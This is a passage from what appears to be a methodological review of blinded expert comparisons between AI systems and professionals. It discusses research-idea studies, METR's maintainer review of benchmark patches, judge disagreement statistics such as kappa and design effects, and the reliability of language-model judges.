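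The two teams also differ in how much they made public. In *GDPVAL*, a developer known as amaarora (2025) complains that outsiders cannot examine the complete set of tasks for bias or reproduce the results, because OpenAI has not released all of the software that ran the models. Outsiders can inspect the 220 tasks behind the main scores, but people training new models can also access them. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their 240 projects private to prevent this, so outsiders have to trust their description of those projects.

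OpenAI also has an interest in the outcome, since it designed GDPval and reports its own models' scores. But the first results are hard to explain by favouritism, because a competitor's model scored highest.

Neither team reports how a second professional would have scored. The Remote Labor Index treats every freelancer's version as acceptable because the researchers removed projects in which it was not. Freelancers sometimes fail to meet the brief or deliver late, and those who sold their old work had reason to offer projects that had gone well. If a new group of freelancers attempted the same 240 projects, some would fail, but nobody knows how many. Claude Opus 5.5's score of 21% would be much closer to human performance if freelancers scored 60% than if they scored 95%.

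## Whether reviewers' preferences hold up: research ideas and software patches

Most blinded comparisons end once the experts have given their preferences. GDPval's graders chose the better of two documents, but nobody then used both to see which one served its purpose. Two teams have checked expert judgment against a further test. One had researchers judge ideas for experiments and later had other researchers run the experiments. The other asked software maintainers whether they would accept patches that had already passed automated tests.

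### Ideas from researchers and from Claude

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared ideas from a system built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with ideas from specialists in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. The researchers recruited participants through chat groups, social media and a conference, and required each to have published at least one paper at a major AI venue. Forty-nine people each wrote one idea within ten days for $300, plus a $1,000 bonus if reviewers ranked it in the top five. Seventy-nine people reviewed the ideas, including 24 of the writers, none of whom reviewed their own idea.

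All the ideas were about prompting, or how to instruct a language model to get better results. The researchers chose this subject because they wanted ideas that someone could carry out later, and prompting experiments need little computing power. Each writer chose one of seven topics, such as bias or factual accuracy, and the AI system produced an idea on the same topic. Without this matching, reviewers might have preferred one side's ideas because of the topics it tended to pick.

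The system searched for related papers and wrote 4,000 rough ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct. Claude ranked these by comparing them in pairs, and the top-ranked ideas formed a set of 49. One of the researchers picked a second set of 49 by hand from the same pool, and 17 appeared in both sets.

The people and the AI filled in the same template, with fields for the problem, the method, the experiments and a fallback plan. A language model then rewrote every idea in a uniform style, and a researcher checked that the human ideas had kept their content. In a small blinding check, experts guessed the source correctly 50% of the time, no better than chance. The AI's ideas were still longer, averaging about 1,190 words compared with about 900 for the people's, so the AI may have had some of the advantage that long answers had on the patients' forum.

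### More novel, according to the reviewers

Two to four reviewers scored each idea from 1 to 10 on five qualities and spent about half an hour on each review. The table gives the average over the 49 ideas in each set:

| | Human ideas | AI ideas ranked by Claude | AI ideas picked by a researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.86 | 5.62 | 5.78 |
| Excitement | 4.56 | 5.18 | 5.45 |
| Feasibility | 6.53 | 6.30 | 6.41 |
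| Expected effectiveness | 5.10 | 5.48 | 5.57 |
| Overall | 4.69 | 4.83 | 5.32 |

Both AI sets scored significantly higher than the human ideas on novelty, and the hand-picked set also did so on excitement. No other difference was significant in this analysis.

The specialists probably did not submit their best ideas. Thirty-seven of the 49 thought up their idea for the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas. The AI's entries, by contrast, had been picked as the best from a large pool. A specialist with a year to choose a project would presumably have offered a stronger idea.

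The reviewers also agreed very little about individual ideas. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves and tested whether the halves agreed on which ideas ranked in the best and worst quarters. They agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. On the same measure, reviewers of full papers agreed 66% of the time at one major AI conference and about 72% at another. Averaging over a hundred or so reviews can still reveal a real preference for one group of ideas over the other, even when any single idea's score is mostly noise.

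The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but barely with their scores for feasibility (0.10). An exciting, novel proposal could therefore score well even if it was unlikely to work.

### Carrying out 43 of the ideas

For their follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited researchers to carry out the ideas. Each participant named preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them, without learning whether it came from a person or the AI. They had three months to run the experiments and write a paper of at least four pages. Forty-three finished, 19 with human ideas and 24 with AI ideas, after an average of 103 hours' work. Then 58 reviewers, who also did not know where the ideas had come from, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code.

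The table compares the new scores with those the same 43 ideas had received as proposals:

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas, which had led on every row, now trailed on all of them. Their overall score fell by almost two points, while the human ideas' score fell by about 0.6.

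It is less clear that the AI ideas ended up worse. If each review counts as a separate observation, the human ideas scored significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. But reviews of the same paper are not independent, because one badly run project can produce four or five low scores. When Si and colleagues counted each project once, none of the differences after execution was significant. They say they could not confirm their preregistered hypothesis that the two kinds of idea would differ in their final scores.

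There is stronger evidence that the AI ideas' scores fell further than the human ideas' scores. The difference was significant on all four measures, and comparing each idea with its own earlier score removes much of the variation between good and bad ideas. The small sample therefore leaves open whether the human ideas were better in the end, but it is not a good explanation for why the AI ideas lost their lead.

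### Why the AI ideas fell further

Si and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to what reviewers could see. Reviewers of proposals had to guess whether a method would work, and many assumed it would. One wrote of an AI idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results, and noticed when a method barely beat a simple prompt, cost too much to run or lacked a comparison with earlier work. The human ideas were reviewed the same way, so the AI ideas must have had more faults that don't show in a proposal, or have benefited more from the reviewers' optimism.

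The participants might instead have damaged the AI ideas while carrying them out. They made about three changes per project for both kinds of idea, and the researchers allowed changes only to the details of the experiments. One type of change affected only AI ideas. Six of these called for people to rate the results, and the participants used automatic ratings instead to save time and money. Reviewers had been excited that an idea called "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting" would involve native speakers of several languages, and a later reviewer complained that the finished study had no human ratings. Leaving out all six projects did not change the main result. Whether the substitution was unfair to the AI is also debatable, since its instructions had asked for ideas that someone could finish in three months.

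The people who carried out AI ideas spent an average of 94 hours on them, compared with 113 for those who carried out human ideas. The shorter time could have hurt their results, although they also reported knowing their topics slightly better. Reviewers gave the two groups nearly identical marks for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea, so a large difference in care seems unlikely.

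Another possible explanation is luck in the original scores. The 24 AI ideas that people carried out had scored 6.00 on expected effectiveness as proposals, while the two full AI sets had averaged only 5.48 and 5.57. The 19 human ideas had scored 4.83, slightly below the average of 5.10 for all human ideas. A high score from three reviewers is partly luck, and new reviewers would probably have given a lower one even without an experiment. If both groups had returned to their averages, the AI's lead on effectiveness would have shrunk from 1.17 points to 0.4 or 0.5. Instead, the AI ideas ended up 0.66 points behind, so luck could account for roughly 40% of the change. It explains almost none of the change in novelty, where the executed ideas had started close to average.

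The length of the proposals may also have mattered. In the follow-up, people wrote every paper, so the AI's ideas could no longer benefit from longer or more detailed prose. The study cannot separate this effect from the effect of seeing results.

The final scores don't directly measure how good the ideas were. Only one person tried each idea, and someone more skilled might have made a failed one work. A panel again judged the outcome, though with far more evidence. All the ideas concerned prompting, and the AI's came from a June 2024 model, so the results are poor evidence about what current models can propose. Untested ideas will probably remain hard to judge, whoever proposes them.

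### Patches that had already passed

In software, automated tests usually come before human review. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, contains 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. An AI agent writes a patch (a set of changes to the code) and succeeds if the patched program passes tests written by the people who originally fixed the problem. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated how many passing patches the projects' maintainers would accept.

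METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and smaller comparison covering 18 tasks, had given METR reason to doubt the tests. AI agents often wrote working code that nobody could use without changes, for reasons such as poor formatting or too few tests. METR's own staff had reviewed that code. For the new study, METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest.

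The maintainers reviewed 296 patches written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The patches addressed 95 of the benchmark's problems, and most had passed its tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged (added to their code) years earlier. They either accepted each patch or requested changes.

METR did not tell the maintainers who had written any of the patches, although they knew that some came from people. METR does not claim that the blinding worked. AI-written code has recognisable patterns, and a maintainer might remember a human patch that was already part of the project.

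The maintainers reviewed the patches in GitHub, as they normally would, but without the usual automatic checks, which would not run on such old versions of the projects. METR told them that the patches had passed tests. It also asked them not to penalise patches for lacking tests of their own, which favoured the AI because the agents had not been told to write any.

### Half the patches, after an adjustment

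The maintainers would have merged only between a third and a half of the AI patches that passed, depending on the model. But they also accepted only 68% of the human patches, all of which the same projects had previously merged. METR treated 68% as the best score to expect from these reviewers and divided the AI scores by it, so a model whose patches would be merged for 34% of problems gets an adjusted score of 50%. With this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the automated ones, and METR concludes that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

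METR's error bars leave out the uncertainty in the 68% baseline. For 32 acceptances out of 47, a rough 95% interval runs from 54% to 80%, so the 50% in the example could be anything from about 43% to 63%. Dividing by the baseline also treats the maintainers' rejections of human patches as noise. Some may have been sound objections to code that a project should not have merged, or may reflect standards that had risen since.

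The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches were at least 80% of the way there, which suggests that many of the rejected ones had only small problems. Even when reaching 80% counted as success, the AI's adjusted scores were only about half as high as the tests implied, so fussiness over the last details does not explain the gap.

The gap was 18 points at scikit-learn, 23 at Sphinx and 43 at pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so it is impossible to tell whether pytest's larger gap reflects stricter standards across the project or a stricter individual maintainer.

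### What a maintainer sees and a test does not

METR sorted the rejections by their main reason. Some patches didn't solve the problem, despite passing the tests, or broke something elsewhere in the program. Others worked, but their code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The reasons for rejection changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but also produced more patches that maintainers considered broken. Claude Opus 4 produced patches with nothing worse than poor style for many problems that earlier models had failed outright, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved the style. GPT-5's code quality was considerably weaker than the Anthropic models'.

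A complaint about style often concerns what will happen when someone next edits the code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark by Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. The task was to create one function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest the old way. The output was identical, so the patch would have passed an ordinary test. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line would go there. The project's maintainer had made this a reason to reject a patch.

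Tests also cannot show whether a change was worth making. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) reports that the number of proposed changes awaiting review at the open-source project Apache DataFusion grew from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October. Lamb, who reviews such proposals, still sees much AI-written code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem, or one that nobody has. The maintainers in METR's study were unlikely to see this fault, because every patch they reviewed addressed a problem that the project had already decided to fix.

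Lamb also points out that a proposed change used to show that its author had made an effort to learn the project, and that reviewers responded with effort of their own. Blinding removes this information, which makes the judgment of the code fairer but less closely matched to how maintainers decide.

### METR's cautions and the newer models

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt, whereas human developers normally revise their patches after feedback, as they had for the human patches in the study. METR therefore warns against treating the results as a comparison between AI and people. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style faults. METR found weak signs that maintainers' scores were rising more slowly than test scores, but these disappeared when it included only models that were the best of their time.

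The newest model in the study dates from September 2025. Cognition's benchmark has tested later models against similar standards, but by a different method. More than 20 maintainers wrote the criteria for tasks from their own projects, and automated tests and a language model apply them. A patch that fails any essential criterion scores zero, and other patches get a score for overall quality. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra second with 42.8%. Since no patch can score above 100%, Opus 5.5 must have met all the essential criteria in at least 45.5% of its attempts.

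These figures are not comparable with METR's. The tasks are much larger, no person looks at each patch, and there is no panel to blind. Cognition also sells coding tools, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an outside page on the previous version, takes its results from Cognition's leaderboard. The scores suggest that even the best models of late 2026 often submit work that would fail the maintainers' criteria. It is unknown how often METR's four maintainers would accept those models' patches for the original problems.

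### When the tests or the maintainers are wrong

Maintainers and tests can both misjudge a patch. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) examined 90 AI patches for Django, a tool for building websites, that had all passed the benchmark's tests. A stricter set of tests had rejected 60 of them, including many bad patches but also eight that were found on inspection to be valid. Seven of the eight had failed because a test required some detail of the official fix that was not in the problem report, such as the name of a function, and one because the test was broken. Of the 30 patches that passed the stricter tests, three were wrong because they mishandled inputs that no test tried.

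METR looked for this kind of unfair rejection in the original tests. Its maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches for 27 problems and found a valid patch for only one problem. That is reassuring, but the patches were not a random sample.

Maintainers also make the opposite mistake, accepting code that doesn't do what its author claims. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) timed 30 merged changes that AI agents had written to make software faster. Nine brought no significant improvement or made the program slower. Nearly half also changed how the program behaved on inputs that the accompanying tests didn't cover. Automated measurement was more reliable than the maintainers' judgment in this case, because a maintainer can't tell how fast a program runs from a plausible explanation and tidy code, just as the reviewers of research proposals couldn't tell whether a method would work.

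Researchers can also check reviewers' judgments by tracking code after it is merged. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 37,623 proposed changes from five commercial agents and comparable human contributors through review and 90 days of maintenance. No agent's code needed more maintenance per line than the human code. Projects undid changes by OpenAI's Codex half as often as human changes, and changes by Devin 1.3 times as often. The agents may have received easier tasks, and some design faults take longer than 90 days to cause trouble. The maintenance record also covers only code that reviewers accepted. Projects don't run the patches they reject, so nobody can observe how many of the patches that METR's maintainers rejected would have worked well.

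## What a score means when the experts disagree

The judges approved MYCIN's prescriptions in 65% of their verdicts, but they often disagreed about the same prescription. Such disagreement lowers the score that even an excellent prescriber can get and affects the score's precision. It also leaves unclear which judge, if either, was right.

### How much MYCIN's judges disagreed

According to Letsinger's reanalysis in *The Problem of Evaluation*, pairs of judges in the meningitis study agreed on an average of 59.1% of the 100 prescriptions. Between three and five judges approved 53 of the prescriptions, so neither side had two thirds of the panel in those cases.

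Letsinger did not report a kappa, but the published figures allow a rough calculation. The judges approved 428 of the 800 prescriptions they marked, or 53.5%. Two judges who each approved 53.5% at random would both approve or both reject about half the time:

chance agreement = 0.535² + 0.465² ≈ 0.502

κ = (0.591 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.18

If all eight judges had voted at random with the same approval rate, about 70 prescriptions would have lacked a two-thirds majority. The actual number was 53, so the judges shared a standard, but a weak one.

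Letsinger looked for a pattern in the disagreement that would let him correct for it. Agreement varied little from case to case, so he couldn't remove most of the disagreement by setting aside a few odd cases. It varied even less from one prescriber to another. Differences in strictness didn't explain the disagreement either, because judges with similar approval rates agreed no more often than other pairs (rank correlation 0.04). He found faint signs of two schools of thought, but one judge agreed more than average with the members of both.

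### Why disagreement pulls scores towards the middle

If the judges had agreed no more often than they disagreed, every prescriber would have scored around 40 out of 80, regardless of skill.

A simple model shows what happens when judges agree a little more than that. Suppose half of all prescriptions meet a standard that the judges share. Each judge applies the standard to some prescriptions and in effect tosses a coin for the rest. To agree 59.1% of the time, the judges would have to apply the standard in about 43% of their verdicts. A perfect prescriber, who always meets the standard, would win all of those verdicts and half of the other 57%, for a score of about 71%. A prescriber who never met it would still score about 29%.

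The actual scores in the meningitis study ran from 30% for the medical student to 65% for MYCIN, and the judges' own treatments averaged about 70%. The model is too crude for the close match to mean much, but it shows how 65% could be a good score. It also suggests that the developers' target of majority approval in 90% of cases was out of reach, since the model's perfect prescriber would win majority approval in about 83%.

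Disagreement among the experts also shrinks the differences between prescribers' scores. In this model, if one prescriber meets the standard ten percentage points more often than another, their scores differ by only about four points.

### When one verdict dominates

Kappa can also be low when judges rarely disagree, as with the Remote Labor Index. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment on choosing the next test, two physicians agreed on 113 of 130 test plans (87%), yet kappa was only 0.26 because most plans received the same favourable verdict.

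That kappa is not much higher than the one for MYCIN's judges, even though Brodeur and colleagues' judges disagreed less often, on about one verdict in eight compared with about four in ten. But they saw so few bad plans that their agreement is poor evidence that they could recognise one.

Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, give an invented example of why this matters. An AI system writes 100 clinical notes, and clinicians find that five are unsafe because they omit an instruction about emergency care. Two AI judges then check the same notes:

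| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe notes caught, out of 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Safe notes wrongly flagged, out of 95 | 0 | 5 |
| Agreement with clinicians | 95% | 95% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.64 |

Judge A is useless as a safety check, but the agreement rate doesn't show it. Kappa distinguishes the two judges here, but the number of unsafe notes each one caught is easier to interpret and more useful to a hospital.

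### Why 80 ratings are not 80 independent facts

MYCIN's 65% comes from 80 verdicts. If they were independent, the usual formula would give a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points. But the verdicts concern only ten prescriptions. If one patient had a condition that MYCIN handled badly, several judges would mark it down for the same reason.

Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, which shows how much information a sample loses when its observations come in groups:

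design effect = 1 + (ratings per case − 1) × correlation between ratings of the same case

With eight ratings per case and an assumed correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.3 = 3.1. The 80 verdicts then carry as much information as about 26 independent ones (80 / 3.1). The margin grows to about 18 points, so MYCIN's true approval rate on similar cases could be from 47% to 83%.

The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption. For yes-or-no verdicts, kappa roughly estimates the same correlation. Using the kappa of 0.18 instead gives about 36 independent verdicts and a margin of 16 points, which is still much less precise than 80 independent verdicts would give.

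These margins apply to MYCIN's score alone. The comparison with the Stanford faculty is somewhat more reliable, because everyone prescribed for the same ten patients and a hard case could lower all their scores. But the significance test Yu and colleagues reported seems to treat each judge's total for a prescriber as one observation, since its degrees of freedom (9 and 70) fit that design. Such a test accounts for the chance that another panel would have voted differently, but not that ten other patients would have changed the ranking.

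The same formula shows whether to add cases or judges. The table again assumes a correlation of 0.3 and a score of 65%:

| Cases | Judges per case | Total ratings | Equivalent independent ratings | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 80 | 26 | 18 |
| 10 | 16 | 160 | 29 | 17 |
| 20 | 8 | 160 | 52 | 13 |
| 40 | 2 | 80 | 62 | 12 |

Doubling the number of judges barely improves the score's precision, and with only ten cases, even an unlimited number of judges would leave a margin of error of 16 points. A score from 40 cases with two judges each is more precise than one from 20 cases with eight judges each, and it requires half as many ratings.

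Adding judges is worthwhile when they agree so little that each new opinion adds almost as much information as a new case. It also makes sense when each case takes a lot of work, like the research ideas that took about 100 hours each to carry out, or when the aim is a reliable verdict on a single piece of work. The formula also treats judges as interchangeable, so it doesn't show when the result depends on one person's standards, as it did for the pytest patches in METR's study.

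Some researchers handle clustering well. *Large Language Models in Perioperative Antithrombotic Management* states that its ratings, from two evaluators on 100 scenarios, are not independent observations. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) had five blinded experts score reports on 60 cases, then combined the scores for each case before comparing models with physicians. This gave them 60 observations instead of 300. DeepSeek-R1 still beat the physicians' average in 58 of the 60 cases, so its lead did not depend on a few lucky cases.

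### Mistakes and differences of opinion

Two judges may disagree because one overlooked an allergy in the notes, an error that more care could prevent. They may also disagree because they weigh the risks differently after reading the same facts. Such differences may be normal in the profession, and forcing the judges to agree would only hide them.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, looked for the sources of disagreement in a much larger panel than MYCIN's. HealthBench is an OpenAI test of how well language models answer health questions. For part of it, 186 physicians judged whether answers met stated criteria. Usually two physicians judged each answer against each criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

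Consistent differences between strict and lenient physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Leaving out the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Like Letsinger's analysis, this suggests that replacing unusually harsh or generous judges would do little to reduce disagreement. The choice of criterion explained another 15.8% of the variation.

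Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to how physicians react to particular cases, but not all of that is disagreement. Their statistical model has no term for the quality of each answer, so the remainder also includes good answers that both physicians passed and bad ones that both failed. Physicians gave a "met" verdict 77% of the time. If they had given verdicts at random at that rate, about 35% of pairs would have disagreed. Only 22.5% did, which gives a kappa of about 0.36. By this rough calculation, disagreement over particular answers is still the largest part of the variation, at about 60%, and real differences between answers account for about 20%.

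Other physicians had labelled some of the questions by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Where a question was ambiguous or lacked necessary context, the odds of a split were 2.55 times as high as for questions without uncertainty. That would raise a split rate of 20% to about 39%. Where the medical evidence was uncertain, the odds were practically unchanged.

Surprisingly, real medical uncertainty made no difference. Perhaps physicians who would choose different treatments can still agree that an answer should admit the doubt. Criteria about hedging did have the lowest disagreement of the seven groups, at 19%. The practical lesson is to give judges complete cases, although missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

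Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest deciding separately for each criterion what a disagreement means. A clinical note either contains the instruction to seek emergency care or does not, so if two clinicians disagree about that, one is mistaken. But both may have a defensible view on whether the note is complete enough. The paper cites an audit in which three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts. The urologists agreed so little on which of an AI checker's warnings mattered that the checker's measured accuracy depended on whose opinion was used as the reference.

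### Four ways to combine the verdicts

The rule for combining verdicts can change a result considerably. MYCIN led the Stanford faculty's average by less than ten percentage points on individual verdicts, but by 26 points when the same verdicts were scored by majority approval.

**Majority vote** works well when there is one right answer and the judges make independent mistakes. If three such judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time. Voting doesn't correct mistakes the judges share, and it treats a narrow majority like a unanimous one. A panel with an even number of judges also needs a rule for ties. The MYCIN evaluation counted a 4–4 split on one case as a failure. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (2026), Pakull, Warmer and colleagues treated 2–2 splits as ambiguous.

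The median suits ratings on a scale because a single extreme mark cannot move it far. But sometimes the extreme mark matters most. If four judges give a treatment plan 5 out of 5 and the fifth gives it 1 after noticing a fatal dose, the median is still 5.

**Adjudication** would give the fifth judge a chance to point out the dose. It is the best method for errors that one judge can demonstrate to another. On questions of taste, the most senior or stubborn person may win, and the agreed score then hides the original split. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend keeping the original ratings and choosing the procedure in advance. They also advise rechecking a random sample of the cases where the judges agreed, because they may have made the same mistake.

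Reporting the full spread of the experts' judgments preserves the most information but doesn't produce a single winner. A hospital could learn more from the even split over penicillin in MYCIN's meningococcal case than from being told that MYCIN failed to win a majority.

### When the reference answer is wrong

Experts can also agree on a wrong answer. If the reference answers are wrong in 5% of cases, a system that is always right scores 95%, while one that repeats the experts' mistakes scores 100%. This problem gets worse as AI systems improve, because a larger share of their apparent errors will be errors in the reference.

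Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, tested for this at a large public hospital in South Africa. Panels of two specialists agreed on reference diagnoses for 300 patients, and three language models scored ten AI models' diagnoses against the panels' diagnoses. The researchers then gave the 20 cases in which the models and the panels disagreed most to the two most senior panels, who could see both sides' diagnoses.

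With the senior panels' diagnoses as the new reference, the original panels averaged 2.57 out of 5. Nine of the ten models scored higher, led by GPT-5.1 with 3.29. Bassett and colleagues estimated that two models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, each had a more than 95% probability of really being better than the original panels on these cases.

This is good evidence that some of the models' supposed failures were the panels' mistakes. It does not show that the models were better diagnosticians overall, because selecting the most disputed cases tends to pick out the panels' worst errors. The senior physicians may also have adopted a model's suggestion that they wouldn't have thought of themselves. The disputed cases were only 7% of the total, so even if correcting them had raised a model's score by two points in each, its average over all 300 cases would have risen by just 0.13.

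Reference answers can be wrong even in fields where calculation can settle a dispute. For *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics from leading researchers, with answers that a computer could check. They initially marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, but then found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, all the disputed answers were right, and Astra's final score was 49 out of 50.

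Three such errors would have lowered Astra's score by six percentage points, its entire lead over Claude Opus 5.5. Chandra and colleagues also accepted more answers to two problems whose wording allowed more than one convention. This kind of rechecking has its own bias, because reviewing only the answers marked wrong can raise a score but never lower it. If the expert and the model made the same mistake, the model's answer would still be marked correct.

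### When a language model can replace the panel

Bassett and colleagues used language models as judges because they needed more than 10,000 evaluations, far more than their specialists could supply. On diagnosis scores, the models' rankings correlated more closely with the original panels' rankings (0.68) than a second group of physicians' rankings did (0.40). However, the second group scored only 30 cases, and the models were about a point stricter than the panels until the researchers adjusted the models' scores.

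Model judges do best on a narrow task with clear rules. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* describes one that checks an AI assistant's answers to patients' questions about surgery. The judge agreed with physicians on 93.1% of 1,285 exchanges, with a kappa of 0.85, which is far better than the agreement among MYCIN's judges. The reported margin of error of 1.4 points is probably too small, because it assumes the exchanges are independent even though they came from only 112 patients.

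A high agreement rate on one question does not guarantee good judgment on another. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a test in which AI judges assessed a system that advises on the care of children. The judges agreed with physicians when rating safety on a scale, but when instructed to give a pass or fail, they passed between 89% and 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

AI judges are also bad at noticing omissions. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI judges did only slightly better than chance at distinguishing a complete clinical note from the same note with a fact removed. A note can read well even if it leaves out the instruction to return if the chest pain comes back.

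Pakull and colleagues tested the effect of replacing a hospital's experts entirely with models, using six models and German clinical texts that included summaries and letters to patients. Using the models instead of the experts changed the winner in 41.7% of paired comparisons. Depending on the model, between 17% and 34% of verdicts reversed when the order of the two texts was swapped, and all the models tended to favour text written by AI. A hospital can run these models on its own computers to protect patients' privacy, but stronger commercial models might do better.

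A score also depends on what the judge can see. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, inserted mistakes into correct runs of an AI agent that uses patients' health records. Model judges that saw only the agent's final answer flagged 56% of the correct runs as unsafe, and they could not detect mistakes that left the answer unchanged. They were considerably more reliable when they could see the agent's steps and the patient's records. Because Ghafouri had inserted the mistakes, the test did not need a panel to agree on what was wrong.

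Before a model replaces a panel, researchers should test it on enough bad answers to measure how many it misses. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) shows that an ordinary sample may not contain enough. Physicians reviewed 210 answers in two sets, but rated too few as unsafe to measure how often the model judge missed one. The study therefore added 72 answers about cases with missing or uncertain information, chosen without looking at the judge's verdicts.

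Even a well-tested judge becomes less trustworthy once developers use its scores to improve a system, because they may keep whatever errors it overlooks. The same study tried a prompt meant to stop models from giving overconfident answers. The prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points according to one AI judge, and by 13.1 according to a judge from another company's family of models. It also lowered the share of correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model, a drop that scoring only overconfidence would have missed.

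## Choosing the panel, the human comparison, the cases and the blinding

Two teams can test the same AI system blind and reach opposite conclusions, because each has to decide who judges, whom the system competes against, which cases both sides work on and what the judges know. The table compares these choices across the main studies. Its last row covers *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (Li, Mo and colleagues, September 2026), in which an AI system and practising audiologists (specialists in hearing problems) interviewed the same simulated patients.

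| Study | Judges | Human comparators | How researchers chose the cases | Question to the judges | Blinding check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues (MYCIN) | 8 outside meningitis specialists | 5 faculty members, 3 trainees and the treatment given | Difficult past cases, varied by rule | Is the prescription acceptable? | None reported | MYCIN 65%, faculty 42.5% to 62.5% |
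| Ayers and colleagues (forum questions) | 5 health professionals, all co-authors | Volunteer physicians | At random | Which reply is better? | None reported | ChatGPT preferred in 78.6% |
| Krichevsky and colleagues (drug questions) | 3 co-authors | A hospital's drug information service | Consecutive | Which answer is better? | At least 69 of 70 pairs correct | Physicians preferred in 97% to 100% |
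| Tu and colleagues (AMIE with actors) | 33 specialists | 20 primary care physicians, typing | Written scenarios | Ratings on 32 criteria | None reported | AMIE ahead on 30 |
| Brodeur and colleagues (emergency patients) | 2 internists, both co-authors | 2 internists | At random from admitted patients | How close is the list to the final diagnosis? | "Can't tell" for 84% and 94% of lists | At triage, o1 67%, physicians 55% and 50% |
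| Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (AMIE in a clinic) | 8 internists, apparently all co-authors | The patients' own clinicians | Patients who volunteered | Which plan is better, or do they tie? | 59% correct | 47 ties, clinician better for 26, AMIE for 25 |
| Patwardhan and colleagues (GDPval) | People in the same occupation | Experienced professionals | Tasks that professionals wrote from their own work | Which version is better, or do they tie? | None reported | Best first model won or tied 47.6% |
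| Mazeika and colleagues (Remote Labor Index) | Trained evaluators | Paid freelancers | Past projects, with some categories left out | Would a client accept it as equally good? | Not blinded | Best first system 2.5% |
| Si and colleagues (research ideas) | 79 researchers | 49 researchers | Seven set topics | Scores from 1 to 10 | 50% correct | AI ideas more novel |
| METR (software patches) | 4 maintainers | Patches already merged | Mostly patches that had passed tests | Would you merge it? | None reported | About half of passing AI patches mergeable, after adjustment |
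| Li and colleagues (audiology) | 4 audiologists, some also comparators | 17 audiologists, typing | Published teaching cases | Ratings on 21 items | None reported | AI 4.30 out of 5, audiologists 2.96 |

### Who judges

Experts from neighbouring specialties can give the same work different marks. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI tools that advise emergency patients how urgently they need care. Two critical-care clinicians gave the tools average scores of 5.75 and 4.63 out of 6. Two emergency physicians gave them lower scores, 5.41 and 4.53, but ranked them in the same order. The emergency physicians were stricter mainly about prudence and whether users could trust the advice. However, they could see the earlier scores, so the two panels might have differed more if they had worked independently.

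Two people without clinical training also rated how well the tools communicated. Their ratings barely correlated with the clinicians' (0.13 for one tool and −0.12 for the other). This may be partly because clinicians gave the better tool nearly full marks throughout, which left little variation to correlate. Still, clinicians are evidently a poor substitute for patients for judging whether advice is clear.

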